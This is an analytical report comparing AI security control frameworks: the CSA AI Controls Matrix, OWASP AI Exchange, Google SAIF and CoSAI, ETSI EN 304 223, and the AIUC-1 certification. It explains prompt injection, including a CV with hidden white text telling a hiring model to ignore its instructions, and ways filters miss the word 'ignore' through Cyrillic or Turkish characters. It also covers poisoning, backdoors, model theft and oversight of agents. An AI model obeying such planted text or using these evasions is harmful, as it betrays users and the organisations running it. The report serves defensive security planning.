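Bregkou calls MDS a "key structural differentiator" and argues that generative AI amplifies threats to models. This explains why the CSA wrote new controls, but the reasons for putting them in a new domain are mainly practical. A separate domain makes the thirteen controls easy to find, and nobody has to reinterpret an old control on malicious code to cover a file of weights. Most of the controls require knowledge of machine learning, so a company could assign them to the team that builds its models, and an auditor with the right expertise could assess them together.

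The domain also caused existing users little disruption, because the CSA left the other domains in place. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* welcomed the decision to build on existing frameworks rather than "reinvent the wheel".

MDS only weakly supports the ownership argument. Many of the inherited domains, including those on identity, incidents and suppliers, open with a control that requires a policy for the whole subject. MDS opens with the training pipeline and has no such control, so a company could comply with all thirteen of its controls without putting anyone in charge of model security as a whole. Ownership is even more divided between companies, because eleven of the thirteen controls have guidance for more than one role or for roles other than the model provider.

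The case against a separate family comes mostly from people who chose differently, rather than from critics of MDS. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect AI systems to need largely the same controls as other software. Thiergart and colleagues placed even screening for poisoned data under an existing information-flow control. If they are right, a new family would mostly repeat existing requirements under a new heading.

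Open Security Architecture's mapping gives this view some support. It matches all thirteen MDS controls to existing ones in SP 800-53, across at least ten families. Some of the matches are good, such as integrity checks (MDS-08) with SI-7. Others look wrong. The mapping places model signing under controls on personal information, and model documentation under penetration testing.

Some controls within the AICM itself duplicate each other. Auditors check for signed models under MDS-09 and again under AIS-04, which covers secure software development. They look for adversarial testing under MDS-06, MDS-07 and AIS-05, and for red teaming under AIS-09. A company could use the same evidence each time, but only if the teams responsible for the two domains talk to each other.

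The more serious objection is that attacks on models also involve identity, data and suppliers. The controls written specifically for poisoning and prompt injection are in DSP and AIS, although Bregkou says that MDS addresses both, along with unauthorised access to models and the protection of weights. A company that buys pre-trained models has to assess the models' suppliers under STA.

None of the thirteen MDS controls limits who may copy a model's weights. Signatures and checksums reveal whether someone has changed a model, but they don't detect theft, because copying leaves the original intact. Auditors look for access restrictions on weights under IAM-01, staff rules against taking them under HRS-02 and records of access under LOG-07. An assessor who examined only MDS could therefore give a good report to a company where any employee could download the weights.

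Model theft is one of nine threat categories in the spreadsheet's other columns, so a security team can filter the matrix by threat and collect the relevant controls from every domain. A company worried about theft of its weights would do better to start there than with the model domain.

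## OWASP AI Exchange and Google SAIF: grouping by attack and by component

The OWASP AI Exchange goes further than the AI Controls Matrix's threat filter by grouping most of its controls by the attacks they counter. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) mostly groups controls by the part of the system they protect. Neither uses the traditional families as its main headings.

### Four groups in the AI Exchange

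OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications. Rob van der Veer, who works on international AI standards, founded its AI Exchange in 2022. According to the Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, its website has over 300 pages of advice, which anyone may copy and more than 170 experts continuously revise. The project also contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance standard on AI security published in October 2026.

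The Exchange describes over 50 controls in depth and divides them into four groups:

- General controls help against many threats. They cover governance, reducing the amount of sensitive data, and limiting the harm a misbehaving model can do.
- Controls against input threats, also called "threats through use", stop people who attack a model by sending it input. Prompt injection and evasion are in this group.
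- Controls against development-time threats protect the data, the model and the engineers' working environment before release. Data poisoning is in this group.
- Controls against conventional runtime threats stop attackers who break into the running system, for example to alter the model or steal users' input.

The OWASP AI Exchange groups each control with the threat it counters, even if the control is applied at a different time from the attack. In adversarial training, for example, engineers generate inputs that fool the model, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This happens during development, but the Exchange lists it under input threats because it is mainly a defence against evasion. An engineer worried about evasion can therefore find it alongside rate limits and input filters, which operate only once the model is in use.

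To find the relevant threats, an organisation answers a set of questions about its system, such as who trains the model, whether the system adds retrieved documents to the prompt, and whether the model can trigger actions. Each answer adds threats or rules them out, and each remaining threat leads to its controls. Unlike NIST's impact levels, these questions are based mainly on how the system is built.

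The resulting list can be short. A company need not defend against attacks that reconstruct training data if that data isn't sensitive. If a company's only worry about an agent is that it might leak confidential data, and the agent has no way to send data to an attacker, the Exchange considers indirect prompt injection a theoretical threat that needs no treatment. This is sensible advice, but the company has to go through the questions again if the agent changes, for example if someone lets it send email.

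### Conventional controls with a new scope

The Exchange distinguishes AI-specific controls, such as adding noise to a training set, from conventional ones, such as encrypting the training database. It explains the AI-specific controls in detail and mostly refers readers to other sources for the conventional ones, adding only what is different about AI. According to the Exchange, most of the controls an organisation needs are conventional, unless the organisation trains its own model.

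Many controls have a label giving the stage at which they apply and the kind of specialist they need. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* labels MONITOR USE a "runtime information security control" and TRAIN ADVERSARIAL a "development-time AI engineer control". These labels partly serve as families, because a manager can use them to divide the controls between the security team and the people who build models.

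The Exchange also compares its controls with existing standards, especially ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls. For each control, it states how much the standard already covers and what AI changes. The table gives examples from the Exchange's input threats page, *1. General controls* and *3. Development-time threats*.

| AI Exchange control | Nearest ISO 27002 control | How much ISO 27002 covers |
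|---|---|---|
| SEC EDUCATE (security training) | 6.3 Awareness training | All, but the training must include threats to AI |
| MONITOR USE | 8.15 Logging, 8.16 Monitoring activities | All, but monitoring must look for patterns of AI attacks |
| SEGREGATE DATA | 8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments | Part |
| TRAIN ADVERSARIAL | None | Nothing |

Adding AI to the scope of a security program can require new safeguards as well as a longer list of assets. The Exchange's SEGREGATE DATA control is an example. In ordinary software development, programmers test with invented data, and real customer data stays in the live system. Engineers need real data to train a model, however, so the development environment may hold the most sensitive information. The Exchange therefore recommends dividing that environment further, so that only people who work with the data can access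 it.

A control with no counterpart in ISO's standards isn't always specific to AI. The Exchange found no ISO counterpart for DATA MINIMIZE, which removes data that a system doesn't need. But minimising data is an old privacy practice, and SI-12(1) in SP 800-53 already limits the personal information that a system processes.

The SEC PROGRAM control brings AI into an organisation's existing security programme. It lists twelve assets to add, including training data, the model, experiment documentation, model input, and the documents and standing instructions that a system inserts into prompts. The organisation then handles threats to these assets through its usual processes. For example, it might install malware detection on the computers of engineers who work with training data, or warn staff in their regular security training not to leave model documentation lying around.

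For the organisation as a whole, the Exchange recommends five steps under the acronym GUARD:

- Govern: find out where the organisation uses AI, assign responsibilities and set policies.
- Understand: work out which threats apply and which controls are the supplier's job.
- Adapt: extend existing threat modelling, testing, supplier management and software development to AI.
- Reduce: limit sensitive data and the harm that a wrong or manipulated model can do.
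- Demonstrate: collect evidence that the safeguards work.

According to the Exchange, AI does not need a separate secure development framework. The Exchange groups its guidance by threat but expects organisations to apply it through their existing policies and teams, which makes its approach closer to NIST's than its headings suggest.

### Prompt injection in the AI Exchange

The Exchange divides prompt injection by who supplies the instructions. In direct prompt injection, a user types them. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides them in material that an application passes to the model. In one of the Exchange's examples, a job applicant uses white text on a white background in a CV to tell the model to forget its instructions and invite the applicant to an interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the language model selecting candidates also reads the hidden text.

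It assigns eight controls to indirect prompt injection. All but the last also apply to the direct kind.

| Control | Where it belongs | What it does against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| MODEL ALIGNMENT | General controls | Trains and instructs the model to resist manipulation |
| LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE | General controls | Limits what the model can do and which data it can reach |
| OVERSIGHT | General controls | Has people or automated rules check the model's behaviour |
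| MONITOR USE | Input threats in general | Logs use and flags suspicious input and output |
| RATE LIMIT | Input threats in general | Slows down attackers who try many variants |
| MODEL ACCESS CONTROL | Input threats in general | Reduces the number of people who can attack |
| PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING | Prompt injection | Cleans and filters input and output |
| INPUT SEGREGATION | Indirect prompt injection | Marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it |

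In the recruitment example, a filter could remove text that people cannot see. Input segregation would put the CV between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as information. Least privilege would let the model rank applicants but not send invitations, and oversight would have a recruiter approve the final list.

The guidance on filters covers individual characters. A filter that searches for the word "ignore" can miss it if the attacker replaces a letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. It can also miss "IGNORE" if the server uses Turkish settings, which convert "I" to a lower-case "ı" without a dot. Programmers who write filters need this detail, which a general catalogue would have little room for.

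The Exchange acknowledges that no detection method reliably finds every manipulative instruction, and that a language model used as a detector may follow one. Accuracy varies between languages, so organisations should measure how many attacks a detector misses in each language they support. Input segregation is only a "partial mitigation", because most current models have no strict mechanism for ignoring marked text. This is another reason to doubt that a company could fully satisfy AIS-15, the AI Controls Matrix's control on distinguishing instructions from data.

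Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which send commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent.

Rate limits and access control also look weaker against indirect prompt injection than the list suggests. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page does not need an account on the system that later reads it. These controls would still hinder an attacker who wanted to test the attack on that system first.

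Because no control is sufficient, the Exchange arranges the defences in seven layers. Organisations should assume that some attacks will get past model alignment and filtering, the first two. The other five limit the damage:

- Human oversight requires a person to approve critical actions. It is slow and expensive, and people who see mostly harmless requests soon approve them without much thought.
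- Automated oversight looks for suspicious behaviour, such as an email summariser that tries to send a thousand emails. It reacts only once the behaviour has started.
- User-based least privilege gives an agent the rights of the person it serves, which are often far more than it needs.
- Intent-based least privilege gives it only the rights its task requires. A summariser could read email but not send it. This is difficult when nobody knows in advance what the task will involve.
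- Just-in-time authorisation gives each agent only the rights it needs at that moment. An agent that only writes the summary would have no access to the mail server.

The Exchange names a flaw in every layer except just-in-time authorisation. Its guidance on LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE suggests that layer has a flaw too, because an organisation's existing access management may not offer permissions that are narrow and short-lived enough.

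OVERSIGHT includes the "Agentic Rule of Two", which says that an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If its task requires all three, a person must supervise it. This rule would be easier to audit than a filter because an assessor could check it from the agent's permissions and inputs, without judging how well the model resists manipulation.

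### Google's six groups

Google's *Controls* lists the 24 controls in SAIF. The data, infrastructure, model and application groups correspond to parts of an AI system, much like the four elements in SAFE-AI. The assurance and governance groups cover activities that apply to the whole system.

Google also states who can implement each control, distinguishing model creators, who train or develop models, from model consumers, who build products with them. One company can be both.

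| Group | Controls | Who can implement them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy technologies, training data management, training data sanitisation, user data management | Creators, with consumers also responsible for user data |
| Infrastructure | Inventory of models and data, access to them, their integrity, secure machine learning tools | Creators, and consumers that store models |
| Model | Input validation, output validation, adversarial training and testing | Both |
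| Application | User access, transparency for users, user approval of agents' actions, agent permissions, agent observability | Consumers |
| Assurance | Red teaming, vulnerability management, threat detection, incident response | Both |
| Governance | User policies, internal policies, product governance, risk governance | Both, except user policies (consumers only) |

A company that builds a chatbot on a hosted model can implement 17 of the 24 controls, or 21 if it stores the model itself. Three are for model creators only. This grouping quickly shows who does what, but it is much coarser than the Cloud Security Alliance's five roles and gives no guidance on dividing a shared control.

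Each control in the first four groups maps to one or more of 15 named risks. Five of these controls address data poisoning: sanitising training data, keeping an inventory, restricting access, checking integrity and using secure tools. Three of them also address model exfiltration, Google's term for model theft. One of the three restricts access to weights, a control that the Cloud Security Alliance's model domain lacks.

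Google's mapping for prompt injection is narrower than OWASP's. It lists input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing, all in the model group. It maps agent permissions to a separate risk, "rogue actions". This is reasonable, since an agent can do harm without an attacker, but an engineer who looked up only prompt injection would find the filters and miss the limits on permissions, which OWASP considers critical because filters fail.

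Google's *SAIF Risk Map* partly makes up for this by showing where in the system each risk is introduced, where attackers can exploit it and where to mitigate it. For example, weak security in the systems that store or run a model introduces the risk of model exfiltration, and hardening those systems mitigates it. An engineer in charge of model storage can use the map to see which risks begin there.

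SAIF's main weakness as a control catalogue is that most of its controls are a single sentence. The one on access calls for minimising internal access to models, weights and datasets. It sets no limit on access and has no blank where an organisation could fill one in, so an assessor would struggle to show that a company had failed it. The one on incident response is to manage the response to AI incidents, with no explanation of how. SAIF does include incident response, though, which SAFE-AI and NIST's overlay outline omit.

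### The CoSAI Risk Map and agents

In September 2025, Google donated SAIF's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. The data became the CoSAI Risk Map, which the coalition committed to keep updating, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025).

The Risk Map keeps Google's six groups but now has 35 controls, eleven more than SAIF. Five of the additions are in infrastructure, four in application and two in data. The model group has not grown, which fits OWASP's view that security for agents has to come largely from the software around the model.

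All four additions to the application group concern agents:

- **Agent inventory management** requires an organisation to register every agent before giving it credentials, track whether it is active, suspended or decommissioned, and block agents that are not on the register.
- **Agent integrity management** checks that a running agent matches its entry in the register. Someone may have changed the agent's configuration or stolen its credentials even though the model's files are intact.
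- **Agent credential isolation** keeps an agent's credentials within one customer's part of a shared system. Its access tokens should last no longer than a single task or session.
- **Agent execution bounds** limit how many steps an agent can take and how many times it can call its tools. The surrounding software must stop an agent that goes in circles or uses too many resources.

CoSAI also extended the existing control on agent permissions. When an agent acts for someone, it may do only what both it and that person are allowed to do. For example, an agent that can read payroll records must refuse to tell an employee a colleague's salary unless the employee is allowed to see it. The same rule applies each time one agent passes work to another.

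Some of the infrastructure controls also matter for agents. One requires a program that calls another, such as an agent calling a tool, to check that the other is still on the organisation's register. An encrypted connection does not confirm this, because it shows only that the other side holds a valid key.

Several of these controls apply familiar ideas to a new kind of component. SP 800-53 already requires an inventory of system components (CM-8) and offers quotas as a way to limit resource use (SC-6). But neither control mentions an agent that keeps calling the same tool, and an organisation could satisfy both without considering that problem.

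The new controls are also much more detailed than Google's. An assessor can check whether an agent has a default step limit, or whether its tokens expire when a session ends. CoSAI has not rewritten all the older controls to the same standard, and the entry on incident response is still one sentence.

Google's two roles have become seven "personas" under CoSAI, including model providers and application developers. These personas determine who owns a control and whom a risk affects. CoSAI reports that Omar Santos, co-chair of its governing board, proposes a four-phase approach based on the personas in an article on using the map. The phases range from risk assessment to building security into software development.

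OWASP has mostly fitted agents into its existing controls. LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE now covers tool permissions, temporary credentials, delegation between agents and much else, some of which CoSAI puts in separate controls. This keeps OWASP's list short, but a control that large is hard to assign to one person. An organisation could also do well on half of it and badly on the rest.

### Easier for engineers, harder for auditors

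Both groupings suit people who design or build a system. An engineer who adds document search to a chatbot can look up prompt injection in the Exchange and get a list of defences, with their weaknesses, before writing any code. In SP 800-53, the same engineer would have to search the AC, AU, SC and SI families and work out which controls mattered. With SAIF, a team that prepares training data can start with the four data controls.

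Auditors have the opposite problem, because much of their evidence is organised by subject. Suppose a company reviews everyone's access rights every quarter and files the results under access control. In the Exchange, those results are relevant to LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE under general controls, MODEL ACCESS CONTROL under input threats and SEGREGATE DATA under development-time threats. In SAIF, they are relevant to controls in both the infrastructure and application groups. The auditor has to split the evidence or cite it several times.

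Mappings reduce this work but do not remove it. The Exchange's comparisons with ISO 27002 help a company that already files its evidence under ISO's headings, and OWASP maintains a wider crosswalk of security standards. The Risk Map links many of its controls to MITRE's ATLAS and to NIST's voluntary guide to AI risk, but not to SP 800-53, so a federal agency would have to make that mapping itself.

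OWASP does not really offer the Exchange as a basis for audits. It directs people who want to assess an application to another of its projects, the AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels of verification.

Grouping by threat can also lead to repetition, because one control can address many threats. The Exchange avoids this by describing each control once and listing its name under every threat it applies to. RATE LIMIT, for example, appears under prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and attempts to reconstruct training data. This works well on a website, where each name can link to its description, but readers of a printed catalogue would often have to turn to another page.

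The general group contains the controls that apply to the most threats, including some of the most important ones. Three of the eight controls for indirect prompt injection are in this group, and they are the ones OWASP describes as key. Someone who read only the page on input threats would find full instructions for filters but little on permissions or human approval.

SAIF's equivalent is its assurance and governance groups, which contain eight of the 24 controls. Google maps seven of them to all risks and says the risks for the eighth, user policies, will vary. Mapping a control like red teaming to all risks is fair, but it doesn't help a company decide what its red team should attack first.

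Some attacks also belong to more than one group. For a backdoor, the Exchange covers the poisoning under development-time threats and the trigger under input threats, so an engineer needs to follow the references between them to get the whole defence. According to the Exchange, rate limits do not help against the trigger because the attacker already knows which input will work.

The Exchange also groups controls by the kind of work involved: managing security, building resilient models, watching input and output, and limiting data and behaviour. Some controls appear twice in this grouping too. Continuous testing, for example, counts both as making a model resilient and as limiting its behaviour. The SANS Institute, a security training company, aligned its *Critical AI Security Guidelines* with the Exchange but groups its advice by subject. Much the same advice can therefore serve both kinds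 of reader, if someone keeps the two arrangements consistent as attacks change.

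## The European baseline standard: grouping by stage of the lifecycle

Europe's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, groups its requirements by the stage of an AI system's life, from design to disposal, and mentions particular attacks only within individual requirements. The OWASP AI Exchange also separates development from use, but it does so to sort attacks.

### From UK code to European standard

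The standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January 2025. The government submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body that provides its standards free of charge. ETSI issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then as a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the current edition, version 2.1.1, on 8 December 2025.

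The content changed very little from the UK code to the ETSI standard. ETSI renumbered the requirements, which it calls provisions, and noted which of its roles can correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act, but it kept all 72 provisions of the UK code. The UK government promised to update its code to match the ETSI standard, but its web page for the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no update in May 2026.

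National standards bodies had to adopt this European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards by 30 September 2026. Companies can choose whether to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, so a company that follows it still has to establish separately that it complies with the AI Act.

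### Thirteen principles in five stages

The provisions come under thirteen principles. The last column counts those that contain the word "shall".

| Stage | Principle | Provisions | With "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 5 | 4 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | 9 | 8 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 5 |
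| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
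| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 4 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 1 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **72** | **49** |

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The UK government expects anyone who wants to follow its code to meet at least every "shall" provision. The other 23 are recommendations.

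Under principle 12, operators "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs for anomalies and signs of poisoning, so an operator could meet every requirement of the principle without reading the logs.

Many of the requirements also leave the details open. Developers must put "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights, and organisations must "regularly" review their security training. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lets "regularly" mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. SP 800-53 also leaves such choices open, but requires an organisation to write them down.

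ETSI has a separate document for assessors, TS 104 216. It was still in development after the standard came out, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Developers, operators and custodians

Most provisions name who must act. Three roles have most of the duties, and one organisation can hold several of them.

| Role | Who it covers | Examples of required duties |
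|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts a model or AI system | Keep dedicated environments for development and tuning; document public training data; release hashes of model components |
| System operator | Anyone who deploys or maintains an AI system in their own infrastructure, or deploys one for a client | Test before deployment; log system and user actions; tell users how the system will use their data |
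| Data custodian | Anyone who controls permissions for the data, looks after its integrity or sets policy for its use | Keep an inventory of assets; ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data |

A company that builds a model and runs it internally is both developer and operator. A company that resells models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the scope of the UK code.

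When developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. No known defence reliably stops prompt injection, so almost every operator of a chatbot that reads outside documents should be telling its users about that threat.

ETSI also defines "affected entities", which developers and operators should support after an incident. The definition covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, so it is unclear who or what qualifies.

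### Principle 13 in full

The guide to the standard began as Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned. For each provision, it describes a threat and suggests measures for four imaginary organisations. The first builds a chatbot on another company's model, the second retrains an openly available model to detect fraud, the third sells access to its own large language model, and the fourth is a small organisation that develops an open-access one.

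Principle 13 has two provisions. The first requires a developer or operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model to involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The guide treats this as a choice between secure transfer and secure deletion. That is more sensible than the literal reading, which would require a company to destroy a model because it had agreed to share it. The threat is that someone recovers data without permission, which could lead to a breach, loss of intellectual property or a violation of data protection law.

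The second provision applies when a developer or operator retires a model or system. To counter the threat of access to data left behind, they must again involve the custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

| Organisation | On transfer | On retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot builder | Set procedures for transferring or deleting fine-tuning data, with the custodian's approval | Delete conversation logs, prompts and settings; have the custodian verify the deletion of fine-tuning data |
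| Fraud detection company | Do the same for models and training data, including customers' transactions | Delete past transactions, weights and settings |
| Large model provider | Set a policy for transferring ownership or licences that respects contracts and regulations | Notify customers, then delete their uploaded data after the notice period |
| Open-access developer | Write guidelines for deleting intermediate datasets | Delete training and test data, intermediate versions and unreleased models |

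These measures are useful but limited. The chatbot builder cannot wipe its provider's servers, so it relies on its contract with the provider. The open-access developer can delete unreleased models, but not copies of released models that others have downloaded. Under the guide, the fraud detection company should delete all past transactions when it retires its system, but keep transaction logs for as long as financial regulations require, so the custodian would have to reconcile the two.

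ETSI notes that a person's right to be forgotten may require an organisation to delete part of its data and update the model. Deleting a record from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and principle 13 does not cover that case.

### What the standard takes for granted

The UK government describes its code as an addendum to its Software Code of Practice, so it expects readers to apply both. ETSI's version lists no other document as necessary for applying the standard, and it includes the international security management standard ISO/IEC 27001 only as background reading.

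The provisions nevertheless depend on ordinary security already being in place. Developers and operators must assess outside components "in line with their existing software development processes", follow secure software supply chain processes, and evaluate the access control frameworks they already have. None of the 72 provisions mentions encryption, passwords or physical security, so a company that relied on EN 304 223 alone could lack these basic protections. The guide fills part of this gap with examples that include encrypted storage and multi-factor authentication. NIST's overlays also depend on existing security, but NIST specifies the baseline an organisation must already have.

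ETSI's own comparison in the guide suggests that much of the standard is familiar from general security practice. ETSI says that balancing security against functionality and keeping systems updated are not specific to AI. It also says that the Critical Security Controls, a general catalogue that ETSI publishes and has updated for AI, already deal with tracking and protecting assets.

The material on models, data and prompts is newer. Developers must manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, such as image input in a model that only has to read text. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. Developers should log changes to system prompts, which are the standing instructions given to a model. They should also check whether a model's outputs would let someone reverse-engineer it.

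ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned public data after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to record where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. If someone later reports that a website contained poisoned text, a developer that recorded page addresses and dates can check whether it copied the affected page, and whether it did so before or after the attack. ETSI recommends recording these details but does not require it.

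Under another provision, developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. No company could meet this requirement literally, and ETSI acknowledges under principle 3 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place. An assessor would therefore have to interpret the requirement in light of that acknowledgement.

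### What the consultation changed

The UK government consulted on a draft from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 80% of those who answered the main question supported a voluntary code that would lead to a global standard. At least 83% supported each of the twelve draft principles.

Opinion was more divided on the code's level of detail, with only 45% of respondents saying it had enough to improve security and 32% saying it did not. The government wrongly called the 45% a majority, but it also commissioned the guide. It declined to add more detail to the code itself because it did not want to be prescriptive. It cut the provisions on testing from four to two after respondents said the draft was too detailed on red teaming and pointed out that no agreed international framework existed.

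Several replies led to structural changes. The draft had no end-of-life stage, and the government added principle 13 after respondents suggested one. It merged provisions on infrastructure and supply chains to avoid repetition, and deleted a provision on updates because other parts of the code covered them. It also replaced "data controller" with "data custodian" because the first term already has a meaning in data protection law.

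Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects, though very few supplied figures. The government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. Some respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory immediately. The government declined, citing support for its own approach, and prioritised the ETSI standard.

The government wrote that it had changed the provision on continuously monitoring infrastructure from a "should" to a "shall". Both the published code and the ETSI standard still have "should", so the change appears to have been lost.

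### RAND's alternative: families inside stages

RAND, which devised the security levels behind the SL5 Standard, groups the controls in its AI security tool first by lifecycle stage and then by family, such as access control, incident response or logging. For each control, the tool also lists the threats it mitigates and gives a reason for including it.

The "Operate" stage has separate tables for AI in internal and external products. The internal table has 23 controls in eleven families. Unlike in ETSI's maintenance stage, an access control specialist can go straight to the relevant rows, which require the organisation to restrict the model's interface to authorised users and to protect keys and credentials.

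The drawback is that 19 of the 23 internal controls, including limits on requests, vulnerability scans and tamper-evident logs, appear again in the external table in the same or almost the same words. The family names don't always match. For example, the control on reviewing changes to training data and model code is under "operational security and change management" in one table and "model lifecycle and change management" in the other. If a company that builds both kinds of product doesn't notice that these are the same control, two teams might implement it separately.

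### How well the stages work

Grouping by stage suits the way organisations run projects. A manager can review the design provisions before approving a budget and the testing provisions before a release. It also gives retirement its own heading. SP 800-53 covers disposal too, but spreads it across media sanitisation (MP-6), component disposal (SR-12) and an enhancement on disposing of information (SI-12(3)). MITRE's SAFE-AI included nothing from the media protection family, so it leaves out MP-6. An old model's weights can still be worth stealing, so it is useful to have a heading that reminds people to check what happened to them.

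Grouping by stage works less well for measures that apply throughout a system's life. ETSI avoids much of RAND's repetition by stating most requirements only once, but this separates related ones. Four provisions under principles 2, 5 and 6 deal with access control, covering the AI system's own permissions, sensitive data, the general access framework and development environments. All four are in the design and development stages, although a running system needs access control just as much. Five provisions deal with logs and audit trails, and they are spread across design, development and maintenance.

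The stage headings can mislead operators in particular. Design and development contain 57 of the 72 provisions, while deployment has five, mostly about informing users. An operator that bought a finished model and started reading at deployment would miss its duties to test the system, prepare for disaster recovery and maintain an incident plan. In the guide, ETSI acknowledges that some principles matter at other stages, with testing as its example. The list of roles at the start of most principles is a better way for an operator to find its duties.

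Some systems also move back and forth between stages. The guide's fraud detection company later lets its model learn from new transactions while it is in use, so development continues during maintenance. The standard partly allows for this by requiring fresh data checks when a developer revises a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. It also recommends new security tests after a major update.

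The UK government acknowledges that international frameworks define the stages of the AI lifecycle differently. ETSI matches its five stages to four in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. NIST's overlays use three stages, and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix uses six. A stage in one catalogue may have no exact equivalent in another, so a company that follows more than one has to compare the individual controls.

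## AIUC-1: a catalogue of AI controls only

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Like EN 304 223, it leaves out most general IT security, but it relies on specific companion schemes. According to Bregkou, these are ISO 27001 on security management, ISO 27701 on managing personal information, and SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls. The AI controls therefore have their own document, audit and certificate.

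### Six groups of requirements

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes AIUC-1. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes AIUC-1 as a private assurance standard for "agentic" AI systems. The table combines the control codes in that response with the Cloud Security Alliance's description of the groups.

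| Group | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | Policies on input and output data, limits on an agent's access to data, separation of customers' data |
| B. Security | Adversarial testing, access control, restrictions on what agents can do |
| C. Safety | A list of the product's risks, tests before deployment, outside tests for harmful output |
| D. Reliability | Safeguards against invented answers, limits on the use of tools |
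| E. Accountability | Failure plans, approval of changes, checks on vendors, logs |
| F. Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks and threats to national security |

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against it. AIUC's response refers to a release of 15 July 2026, and another followed in the autumn if the company kept to its schedule.

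Many of AIUC-1's requirements cover familiar subjects, such as access control, suppliers and logging. The catalogue is "AI only" in that it applies these controls to the agent, while other auditors cover the rest of the company.

Logging (E015) shows what this narrower focus can add. AIUC has separate controls for recording general activity and for recording an agent's actions, and others for storing the logs and protecting their integrity. It advised the Financial Stability Board that useful records of an agent include its inputs and outputs, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and any human approvals. A company could omit all of these and still comply with AU-2. AIUC also warned against treating a model's written reasoning as evidence, because it may not reflect the steps the model took.

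Security is one of the six groups, but security controls appear in several of them. B006, in the security group, restricts unauthorised actions by agents, and D003, in the reliability group, restricts the tools agents can use. A company that gave group B to its security team and group D to its product team could have both teams working on the same permissions.

### How a product gets its certificate

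A certificate covers an identified agentic system. An auditor accredited for AIUC-1 assesses the controls that apply to the system, and AIUC runs technical tests. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests while the certificate is valid and requires a full reassessment every year.

Sensiba says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC certifies it. The firm calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification for agents, but it sells AIUC-1 audits and so has a financial interest in praising the standard. Sensiba became a fully accredited assessor in November 2026, according to its press release (Sensiba, 2026). Later that month, the financial software company BlackLine announced that its product was the first agentic platform for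 financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

AIUC-1 assesses the product as its maker has configured it, including its prompts, tools and permissions. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an agent built on it is under control. The same model may be harmless in one product and able to issue refunds in another.

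A certification can become outdated because the configuration it covers can change. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a new model, system prompt, tool or hosting arrangement should trigger a reassessment of whatever it affects. AIUC-1 itself requires a policy on approving changes and a record of each approval (E004). If a company replaces its model the week after a test, the approval record should show the change, but it won't show how well the new model resists attack.

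### B001: adversarial testing

B001 is the requirement that most closely matches the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. An unofficial summary, aiuc1.pages.dev's *Security*, describes it as "Quarterly red-teaming against prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning" by a third party. Resilient Cyber explains that the testers try to manipulate an agent into actions it shouldn't take, including through poisoned tools and multi-step attacks.

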